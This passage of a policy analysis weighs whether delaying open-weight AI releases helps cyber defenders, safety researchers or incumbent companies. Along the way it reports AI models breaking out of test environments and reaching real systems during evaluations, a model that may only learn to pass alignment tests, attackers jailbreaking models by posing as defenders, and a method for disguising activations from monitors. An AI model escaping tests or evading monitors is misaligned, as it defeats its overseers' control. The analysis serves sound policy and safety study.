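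The extra work also takes time. Under the usual disclosure rules, a finder keeps a flaw secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. If a defender reports a flaw at the start of a five-month lag and the maintainer takes the average two weeks to patch it, users have about four and a half months to install the fix before an open-weight model can search for the same flaw. If the report first sits in a queue for four months, users have about two weeks. Flaws in software that nobody maintains stay open however long the lag is.

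Defenders can also lose part of their lead by waiting. VulnCheck found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so other people had found some of them independently or fixed them by chance. Attackers may also be able to find such flaws without a model as good as Mythos.

### What defenders have in their favour

Saxe's point that defenders can check their software before releasing it applies best to new code. Once they have checked it, an attacker with the same model will find much less in it, so defenders need only a model comparable to the attackers', as long as they use it first.

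Old software is different because people are already using it, flaws included. Attackers and defenders both start searching for those flaws the day they get a capable model, and defenders need a head start to fix what they find. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, and a flaw in the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had missed despite running the faulty line five million times. The lag is most valuable for clearing this backlog. It will matter less as the backlog shrinks, unless each new generation of models finds flaws that the previous one missed.

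Saxe also sees defenders' greater numbers as an advantage, but numbers help only if the people with the time and tools can also change the code. The Glasswing figures suggest that this is often true inside a large company and much less often in a volunteer project.

Hugging Face's objection to relying on a single vendor for fixes supports open code more than it supports open models. A community can work on open code with any model, including a closed one, and Anthropic has used its closed models to scan open-source projects. Open models more clearly help defenders who cannot send their data elsewhere or whom a provider refuses to serve.

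### When a delay slows defenders more than attackers

A delay hurts defenders most when the attacker already has a substitute for the open model and the defender does not. Commey makes this point about states, but it also applies to a gang with a reliable jailbreak or a stolen trusted account. In the attack on Hugging Face, the attacker was a closed model running without its normal safeguards.

Delay also hurts defenders more when they could use a new model immediately. A company can investigate a break-in or correct its own settings without waiting for a volunteer's patch or a customer's update. This work often involves private data and real attack code, which are the hardest things to put through a closed service. But it often doesn't require the newest model, so older open-weight models can reduce the harm from delay.

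For flaws in widely used products, a delay in open release probably slows attackers more than defenders. The makers of the main browsers and operating systems can use the best closed models to fix their own code, then send out updates automatically. Criminals who depend on open-weight models have to wait. An immediate open release would help those makers little, and would let attackers search for the same flaws before the fixes arrived.

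Defenders of neglected software are in a worse position. They may have neither trusted access to closed models nor the staff to use an open one, so they lose little when open models are delayed, but they also do little with the extra time. The value of the delay to them depends almost entirely on how well the safeguards on closed models hold back attackers.

These differences put rough limits on D. If openly available exploit-writing would do 100 units of harm a month and closed safeguards stop between a quarter and two thirds of it, an ordinary closed release does net harm only if shut-out defenders lose more than about 25 to 67 units a month. A loss that large is hard to believe while most big software makers can use the closed model and everyone else has an open one a few months older. It becomes more plausible if providers also turn away legitimate defenders, or if a government withdraws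 the closed model from everyone.

Developers can reduce that loss without publishing weights by approving hospitals, small security firms and incident responders before they need help. Open-weight developers can similarly give their partners more time. With three months instead of 11 days, Z.ai's partners could have fixed many more of the flaws its models had found, while defenders elsewhere used GLM-5.2.

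## Whether a delay holds back safety research

A delay may also hold back safety researchers. AISI lists some safety research, including some of its own Model Transparency team's work, among the benefits of open-weight models because it requires access to the weights. How much a delay would harm this research depends on how much of it really needs the weights and whether an older model would be good enough.

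### What researchers can do only with the weights

A lot of safety research needs little more than an account with the model's provider. A tester can ask a model for forbidden information, try out jailbreaks, or put an agent in a simulated network and record what it does. FAR.AI used this kind of access to price its jailbreaks of closed models.

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, needs more than the model's answers. As a model processes text, it computes intermediate values called activations. A researcher who has the weights can record the activations and look for a pattern that appears when, say, the model identifies a prompt as a test. They can then suppress the pattern and see whether the model's behaviour changes. A closed service normally returns only the model's answer, so an outsider may notice a change in behaviour but cannot trace its cause.

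Other researchers retrain a model to study how bad behaviour arises. In emergent misalignment, for example, training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations too. This work does not always require the weights, because some closed developers offer fine-tuning as a service. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that several studies have used such services to bring out harmful behaviour. But providers have good reason to block the harmful training data these experiments use, and customers still cannot see the model's activations.

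Only someone with a model's weights can fully test whether its safeguards survive modification. Besides fine-tuning the model, people can delete parts of it, merge it with another model or store its weights less precisely, and any of these can weaken its safety training.

### What outsiders have learned from open weights

The most useful results so far may be those that corrected developers' claims about their own defences. Several groups have tried to make models "tamper-resistant", so that fine-tuning does not easily restore a dangerous ability or remove a refusal. Their papers often report that a defence withstood thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. Casper and colleagues found that even the best defences lasted only several hundred training steps when other researchers attacked them. One step can use many examples, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the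 attackers clearly did better than the defences' designers had, using fine-tuning that cannot be done through a chat window.

In a second line of work, researchers study whether they can keep a model from learning about dangerous subjects in the first place. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues filtered material related to biological threats out of a model's training data, using less than 1% as much computing as the training. The filtered models resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning. But they could still answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or paper containing the answer, and the filter also removed many harmless documents. Casper and colleagues add that thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A faster release of frontier weights would not have helped with this study, because the researchers had to control what the model learned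 from the start of training.

Other studies needed already published models. Researchers reported in 2025 that watermarks, hidden signals meant to identify a model's output, can become undetectable after common modifications such as fine-tuning or merging. Another group developed a statistical test of whether two models were trained independently. A study cited by Özcan and colleagues found that users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they fine-tune it, and that standard tests often fail to detect this.

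DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest case of a release that gave researchers something new to study. According to Casper and colleagues, it allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier, including work by the interpretability company Goodfire. For the 130 days between o1-preview and R1, outsiders had no open-weight model of similar ability to examine.

### Whether findings carry over to newer closed models

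The lag matters less if what researchers learn from an older open model also holds for the newest closed one. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) offers some evidence that a jailbreak's success on a second model depends on how strong the jailbreak is and how alike the two models are. Age is only one way models differ, and AISI thinks the developer's effort matters most for how well a model resists jailbreaks. A new model from Z.ai may therefore be a poor guide to how well Claude's safeguards hold, even if the two are equally capable.

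A data-filtering result from one model may not hold for another. O'Brien's group and others greatly reduced what their models knew about dangerous biology, while Wallace and colleagues found that OpenAI's filtering made no substantial difference to gpt-oss. Both groups had full access to their models, so the lag cannot explain the disagreement. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filtering explain it, but developers often don't report how much data they removed. It is also unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filters.

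Methods should carry over between models better than measurements do. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can disguise a model's internal activity from defences that monitor it. Anthropic uses monitors of this general kind on Claude, so it can check them for this weakness. The result does not show how often such an attack would succeed against Claude, particularly since an outside attacker cannot see Claude's activations.

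Researchers cannot substitute an older model when the behaviour they want to study appears only in more capable ones. They can learn little about why one model broke out of a test environment by studying another that cannot. In such cases, the lag delays their research by its full length.

For slower projects, the lag is only part of the delay. Suppose a year-long study starts when an open-weight model comes out, five months after a closed model first reached the same level. Its results will appear 17 months after the closed model, instead of 12. In either case, the frontier will have advanced a long way, and the researchers will have to repeat their main tests on a newer model.

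### Evaluators inside the companies

If outsiders could study closed models inside the companies that build them, they would have less need to wait for open ones. In September 2026, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside testers need more than access to a finished model. Apollo says tests of the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company developing it long before release, and much of the risk depends on that company's monitoring and procedures.

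This argument also applies to open weights, because a published model is usually a final version too. Anyone who downloads it can examine its internals, but they will not learn how its behaviour changed during training or what it did on the developer's own computers.

Anthropic was the first to let evaluators in. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced employee-like access for a team from METR. It said Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. The six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not pay METR for this and that METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees. Critics still see a possible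 conflict of interest, point to the record of the auditing industry, and want stronger government regulation.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which set out narrower arrangements with four organisations.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with employee-like access; Anthropic cannot veto publication |
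| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |
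| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

At OpenAI, METR is examining reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. METR can test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and read records of what the model did at that stage. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar range of access, from training to use inside the company. No open-weight release discussed so far has given researchers that much access. Goodfire, which had to wait for R1 in 2025, can now study the internals of OpenAI's models while they are still in training.

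NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but agrees that the terms fall short of the pledge, and thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

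### What the evaluators may publish

Anthropic can require METR to remove information in a few categories agreed beforehand, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

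Two METR publications from 5 November show how much the redactions can matter. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR was therefore able to publish a disagreement with its host, and it described every redaction important to its conclusions.

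The other publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that could help its rivals move faster. That may well be a good reason, but readers still have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

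OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Restrictions of this kind matter because the science is young. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. It is hard to tell whether a model that does well on an alignment test is safe or has only learned to pass such tests. She argues that people cannot develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. The history of tamper-resistant training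 supports her argument, since the designers' figures looked good until other teams obtained the models and attacked them. An embedded evaluator can see more than those teams could, but nobody outside the company can repeat the evaluator's experiments.

### What researchers still lack

Releasing weights earlier would not give researchers several of the things they say they need. Many "open" models come without their training data or full code, so nobody else can reproduce them. Casper and colleagues looked at the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models of 2025, each from a different developer. The documentation for six mentioned selecting training data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two. One model, gpt-oss, came with tests of what happens when someone tampers with it. None of the documentation covered tamper-resistant training or a staged release.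 Some developers may have done such work without reporting it, in which case outside researchers cannot build on it.

Researchers also lack a standard way to test models against tampering. Results change with the training data, the number of steps and other settings, and trying every combination costs too much. Some major open-weight developers do not consistently promise to spare good-faith testers from legal action, and a few impose terms or technical obstacles that hinder testing. Private companies have little incentive to pay for research on safeguards that a determined user will eventually remove.

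### Whether researchers lose as much as attackers

A lag of four to seven months probably hinders most research less than it hinders criminals who depend on open weights. Researchers can usually do something useful with an older model. But such a model is often useless to an attacker who needs a working exploit for a well-defended target, because a model that cannot produce the exploit does not help with that attack.

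A delay is a bigger problem for researchers who study the newest abilities. Until the weights are released, a criminal may be able to use a jailbroken closed model, but a jailbreak doesn't let a researcher read the activations. Embedded evaluators can fill part of this gap, but the METR team at Anthropic and the Apollo team at OpenAI have only 12 people between them. A doctoral student with an unusual idea is unlikely to get a place on such a team, but can start work on an open model the day it comes out.

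An imposed delay doesn't have to affect the two groups equally. A developer that holds back its weights for three months could give them to vetted researchers during that time, or let researchers run experiments on its own servers. The second option is safer because someone could leak any copy the developer gives out. Neither option would give researchers access during the natural lag, because the open-weight model does not exist yet.

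Research into making open-weight models safer depends on published weights more than other safety research does, but it may lose the least from waiting. The best defences against tampering fail after a few hundred steps on models that researchers already have. Until someone finds a defence that works on these models, getting the next one a few months earlier will not help researchers much.

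## What happened after powerful open-weight releases

By December 2026, several open-weight models that people had called dangerous had been public for months, and AI-assisted attacks had risen sharply. Benchmarks and laboratory trials can only suggest how much harm a release might do, but this record is a rough test of both the warnings and the sceptics' reply that little would happen.

### What each side predicted

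Many of the strongest warnings date from the week in April when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Lambert collected some of them in the October essay where he asks whether he was wrong. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model, "it would be an actual disaster". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought attackers would gain unknown exploits for essentially all software, and wrote that "it would be chaos". Anthropic wrote more cautiously that the fallout from the spread of such abilities "could be severe".

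In his June essay on GLM-5.2, Saxe expected criminals to use fine-tuned open-weight models for partly automated break-ins and for "pig-butchering" scams, in which a fraudster spends weeks winning a victim's trust before taking their savings. A model could keep up many such relationships at once, in convincing everyday language and with little supervision.

Lambert made nearly the opposite prediction in early October. By then, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month, and he thought the model had crossed the threshold that made Mythos alarming. Yet he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had leaked in April. He expected more incidents, but as "an acceleration" of existing risks rather than a sudden jump.

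By 30 October, Lambert had grown nervous about his claim, though he still largely stood by it. A burst of critical software flaws had come to light that month, which people were calling "Black October", and reports of hacking had increased. Lambert noted that he was not a cybersecurity expert. He wrote that he should have defined "fine", and he doubted it was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry handles software. He also gave more credit to the people in AI safety who had described a period of instability without exaggerating it.

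Nobody on either side had said how many attacks would prove them wrong, but Lambert's essay suggests a usable dividing line between technology companies having to work much harder to keep people secure and public infrastructure going down.

### Five releases

DeepSeek-R1 has the longest record, because its weights came out in January 2025. The best-documented AI-run attacks of the following year were the extortion and espionage campaigns that Anthropic disclosed, and both used Claude. Nobody has publicly traced a comparable attack to R1.

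DeepSeek's models do appear in later cases. The security company CrowdStrike studied four hacking groups active between May and August 2026. The groups relied largely on Claude but also used DeepSeek's open-weight models, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. One group, working in Spanish and English, compromised at least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina. All four got past the models' safeguards, often by claiming to be doing authorised security tests. Since the groups also had Claude, a closed model, and used it more, these cases are poor evidence that publishing weights made the attacks possible.

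Criminals took an interest in GLM-5.2 within days of its release in June. Axios reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak. Some got the model to explain how to bypass its own restrictions, and others told it they wanted to protect their company from attacks. Criminals who had been buying stolen access to closed models, or ready-made malicious ones, could now build their own. But Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security said much of the AI-written malware in real attacks wasn't very good, and that few criminals had the skill to use AI to attack on a much larger scale. The best-known use of GLM-5.2 that summer was defensive, in the Hugging Face investigation. The Batch's *when guardrails go wrong* cites the investigation as a clear example of open models making defence easier.

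*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that eight weeks after Kimi K3's weights were due in late July, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The summer's most striking break-ins happened during AI developers' own security evaluations, when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

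The release of GLM-5.3's weights on 25 August is the most important test, since both Anthropic and Lambert regard the model as comparable to Mythos Preview. As of early October, Lambert knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to it. The official warnings of November and December are mainly about attack tools that can run on many models, so they don't show whether GLM-5.3 was used in attacks.

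Attackers don't need their own hardware to run an open model without refusals. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, a podcast with Florian Brand, Lambert (2026) discusses companies that sell online access to models already abliterated to remove refusals. Such a company could still keep records and ban customers, so an attacker who uses one has less privacy than one who runs the model at home.

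Kimi K3.1 Pro has hardly been tested. Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, after the rise in attacks had begun, and had deliberately weakened its hacking ability. Either side would have predicted a month without a known attack involving it.

### The rise in attacks from September

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the rise to freely available attack software combined with either cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to closed ones, but did not estimate how much came from each. The NCSC also said that none of the exploited weaknesses were new, that the tools the AI agents ran gave attackers nothing a typical attacker lacked, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented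 nearly everything it had seen.

The software it saw most often was ARTEX, which a Chinese developer had published in July for testing a company's defences. IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026) explains how it works. An operator enters a target and a goal. A planning agent chooses the next step, other agents carry it out with standard hacking tools, and every result goes into a shared map of the target. ARTEX needs a separate language model to do the planning. Traces of ARTEX turned up in attacks on South Korean banks in late September and on Japanese companies in October.

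On 8 October, the developer withdrew the source code, but by then people had made more than 12,000 copies. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. Security researchers run some of them, but the count still supports the window argument's premise that published files cannot be recalled, though these files were attack software rather than weights.

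The best-described campaign began on 17 October. Cornelißen's *ARTEX* (2026) reports that a China-based espionage group, which CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days, and that CrowdStrike confirmed break-ins at nine of the organisations. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) lists extensive intrusions at two Latin American foreign ministries and a compromised interior ministry in the Middle East. No government or victim had confirmed these findings when Bot Mutiny reported them in early November.

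Nine confirmed break-ins in a little over 200 attempts is a success rate of about 4%. That is plenty for software that can attack many targets at once, though it would be poor for a team that spent weeks on each one. Cornelißen reports that the group probably used ARTEX to get into more places faster, while its aims stayed the same.

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes VAPOR PANDA as using DeepSeek and "another commercial LLM" (large language model). This is the largest campaign in which investigators have named an open-weight developer's model. But DeepSeek also sells access to its models as a service, and an attacker using that service would not have needed published weights. The group also had a second model it could have used instead. And if the group works for a state, as many espionage groups do, it is the kind of attacker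 that a delay in open releases holds back least.

Microsoft found another Chinese state-aligned group, Storm-0940, using ARTEX. Its agents tried to sign in to cloud accounts at more than 2,250 organisations after a compromise at the software supplier ConnectWise. In several cases, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation.

On 5 December, the FBI publicly warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors since at least October. (The bureau writes "SI", for "super intelligence", because an executive order requires the term, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.) According to The Hacker News, the attackers' tools automate the steps from scouting a target to stealing its data, but people still direct them.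 The FBI named no victims or culprits and gave no count of incidents. Earlier that week, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such tools, including some at federal agencies. CISA did not say how many were successful break-ins, but it agreed with the NCSC that attackers were using the same techniques on the same weaknesses as before, only faster and against more organisations.

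### Japan's breach reports

Most of these warnings contain no totals. Japan has monthly figures because companies there must report serious leaks of personal data to a regulator. The table combines the dates of major releases with the Personal Information Protection Commission's figures for leaks caused by unauthorised access, published in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*.

| 2026 | Breach reports | Reports per day | Released that month |
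|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | Mythos Preview, to selected organisations |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | GLM-5.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | Kimi K3 announced, ARTEX published |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | GLM-5.3 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | |

Reports of data leaks rose slowly over the summer and then jumped fivefold. The entire previous financial year had only 1,256 reports, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). Four of the six leaks since April that each affected more than 10 million people also happened in the first 16 days of October.

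The number of reports exaggerates the number of attacks. The commission warns that when a company outsources its data handling, both the company and its contractor may report the same event. One break-in at a contractor with many clients could therefore produce dozens of reports. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) suggests that such cases have continued. But the figures also leave out most financial and telecoms companies.

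Double counting is unlikely to explain the whole jump. At September's rate, Japan would have had about 162 reports in 16 days. Even if half of October's 830 were duplicates and none of September's were, the remaining 415 would be more than two and a half times that number.

The commission's figures don't identify the cause of the attacks. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says AI tools powered many of them, which fits the traces of ARTEX in Japan. The timing doesn't show which release mattered. The jump came more than five weeks after the release of GLM-5.3's weights and about three months after ARTEX's release. Criminals may have needed that long to learn to use either one, or the two together.

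### PHP2Shell

The most alarming event of Black October began with closed models. On 21 October, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an outsider take control of a server without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reported that security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) ranks the discovery among AI's most consequential in security so far.

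Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before websites could update. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, and asks whether the industry overreacted. Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, points out that the downtime was a precaution, not evidence that anyone had hacked the sites.

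Two days after the fixes, CrowdStrike judged that practical obstacles would probably prevent immediate, widespread attacks. SC Media UK reported that by 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass exploitation.

PHP2Shell therefore doesn't belong on a list of harms from open weights. It fits the window argument fairly well, since people with closed models found a serious flaw and got it fixed before criminals are known to have used it. But GLM-5.3 had been public for eight weeks by then and was, in Z.ai's tests, about as good as Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding known flaws. If open models had already caught up at finding flaws, the researchers beat attackers because they looked in the right place first. The flaws had been in PHP for years, so attackers could have looked there too.

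### Sexual abuse imagery

AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are the clearest case of serious harm following an open release. In August 2022, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. In the autumn of 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and works to have it removed, counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke UK law.

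David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory said at the time that an older, unfiltered version of Stable Diffusion was by far the most popular tool among people making this material. Stability AI had added filters to later versions, but it could not change the copies people already had.

AI-generated abuse videos came later. The IWF found 3,440 in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. It does not know which model produced each video, and its totals depend partly on where its analysts look. But it has reported that offenders fine-tune freely available video models on real abuse material. The developer of a closed model could block such training data.

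Abuse imagery followed an open release much more directly than cyberattacks did because the model's output is itself illegal and harmful. Defenders have little chance to prevent the harm once the model has produced the image. A hacker with a working exploit, by contrast, still has to reach a victim, move through a network and get paid.

A closed model has caused similar harm. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. In January, the IWF reported finding criminal images of girls that users of a dark-web forum said they had made with Grok.

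The harm spread faster than it had with Stable Diffusion, because Grok was free, needed no technical skill and was built into a social network with hundreds of millions of users. But xAI could respond by restricting the service. It limited image generation on X to paying subscribers on 9 January and, less than a week later, said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The restrictions did not always work. In February, Reuters reporters could still sometimes get sexualised pictures of adults, even after telling Grok that the people pictured did not consent. Regulators could also investigate xAI, which was still running the service.

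A closed model with poor safeguards can do more harm in two weeks than an open model does in its first months, although harm from an open model is much harder to stop. If Grok was the closed alternative in January 2026, delaying an open release would have done little for safety.

### Why it is hard to trace an attack to a model

An exploit or a stolen password looks much the same whichever model the attacker used, so investigators usually need the attacker's files or a provider's records to identify the model. Both sources give a biased sample of cases.

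The files that researchers obtain from attackers come mostly from careless ones. All four groups in CrowdStrike's study had left their AI infrastructure publicly accessible on web servers, and Vapor Panda's control server intermittently exposed its agents' transcripts. The hacker in Addis Ababa made the same kind of mistake. Groups that protect their servers better are missing from these studies, and may be the ones that most value a private model.

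Providers' records can reveal only misuse of closed models. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses prompts that the security company Talos collected from attackers' computers. The logs came from applications such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, so the study mostly shows how criminals use closed services. The same bias may help explain why public information links most known attacks to closed models, a pattern Lambert pointed out in early October.

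The lack of a named case proves little. Suppose GLM-5.3 had contributed to 20 serious attacks, and each had a 5% chance of leaving evidence that identified the model. There would be a 36% chance that investigators had traced none of them to the model. With 100 such attacks, the chance would fall to less than 1%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the lack of a named case is better evidence against hundreds of serious attacks than against a few.

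Investigations also take time. Attackers were using ARTEX by August, but the FBI did not issue an alert about it until 13 November, and a broader public warning followed three weeks later. If connecting an attack to a particular model takes as long, attacks from October may not become public until early 2027.

Publicity may also have inflated the autumn's figures. After weeks of headlines, companies had more reason to check their systems for intruders and probably found some they would otherwise have missed. The NCSC notes that current attack agents are noisy and easy to detect, so defenders may be catching a larger share of AI-run attacks than of ordinary ones. That could change if future tools are built to be stealthy.

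Even perfect records would not show what would have happened without the releases. ARTEX, new open models, resold access and better closed models all spread in the same few months. If GLM-5.3 had never come out, some attackers would have used DeepSeek or a reseller instead, and others might have done without AI.

### How the predictions have fared

No disaster of the kind Wiblin described has occurred. Attackers have stolen data on a very large scale and entered government networks, but the public evidence does not show that they have brought down essential services. A series of outages hit US technology companies and government agencies in November. Skinner reports that officials blamed most on technical faults, though the Department of Agriculture reported a cybersecurity incident.

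Wiblin and Mowshowitz, however, were writing about Mythos getting out in April. GLM-5.3's weights appeared more than four months later, after the software makers in Project Glasswing had used Mythos Preview to fix many of the flaws in their software. Lambert's claim implies a mild result in September, but the result would also be mild if the lag had given defenders enough time to prepare. The slow repair of open-source software is some evidence against the second explanation. The record doesn't show which explanation is right, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the weights had been public in April.

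Lambert's description of an acceleration has held up well, since the NCSC and CISA both describe familiar attacks carried out faster and more often. But his observation that little had changed was out of date within weeks. A fivefold jump in Japan's daily breach reports would be a large acceleration even after a generous discount for double counting.

Brockman warned that the open-weight model due in August would significantly accelerate the threat, which was closer to what happened than the talk of disaster. Attacks increased after GLM-5.3 came out. But if most of them exploited old weaknesses, attackers could probably have carried them out with an earlier model, and the abilities that set GLM-5.3 apart may have contributed little.

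Saxe was right that criminals would direct AI agents through whole break-ins, though many of those agents ran on closed models. No comparable count exists for the scams he predicted. His confidence that defenders can win the race to adopt AI looks premature. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough to run unsupervised.

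The sceptical case may still face a harder test. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike expects low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous over the next 12 months. The strongest evidence against the sceptics would be a wave of attacks on well-defended, fully updated systems, using new exploits that investigators could trace to an open-weight model. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment showed that such an attack is technically possible, but no public report has yet described criminals carrying one out.

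## Whether the delay mainly protects leading AI companies

The companies that sell the leading closed models have an obvious interest in the lag, and critics accuse them of passing off that interest as a concern for safety. The accusation combines three claims: that the lag earns these companies money, that they promote the window argument for that reason, and that the policies they favour would shut out rivals.

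### What the lead is worth

The lag almost certainly earns the leading companies money, but less than their market share suggests. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) studied five months of data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many models. Between May and September 2025, closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue. Open models cost about a sixth as much and scored about 90% as well on a test of graduate-level science. Competition kept open models' prices down. Sixteen companies sold access to DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold access to GPT-5.

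Many customers stayed with the incumbents even when an open model was cheaper and scored higher, which is evidence that the lag does not explain the incumbents' revenue. Nagle and Yue estimate that switching in those cases would have saved customers $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025, about 70% of what they spent. They suggest that habit, the trouble of switching, trust in a brand or wariness of foreign models kept customers from switching.

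That estimate is rough because it extrapolates from a service with just under 1% of the market and compares models only on price and benchmark scores. Open-weight models tend to do better on public benchmarks than on private ones, so some of the closed models that look inferior in the study were probably better in practice. Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

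The hosting company Vercel, which runs a similar service for business software, has published newer figures. The open-weight share in its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers only four Chinese developers that serve their own models, so it leaves out open models hosted by anyone else.

| Service | Period | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Source |
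|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | May to September 2025 | 21% | 4% | Nagle and Yue |
| Vercel | April 2026 | 11% | Under 4% | Vercel |
| Vercel | June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% | Vercel |
| Vercel | July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% | Vercel |

Open-weight models' share of usage varies a lot between services. In a 2026 snapshot of OpenRouter by the investor Tunguz, they accounted for 69% of the tokens that could be classified.

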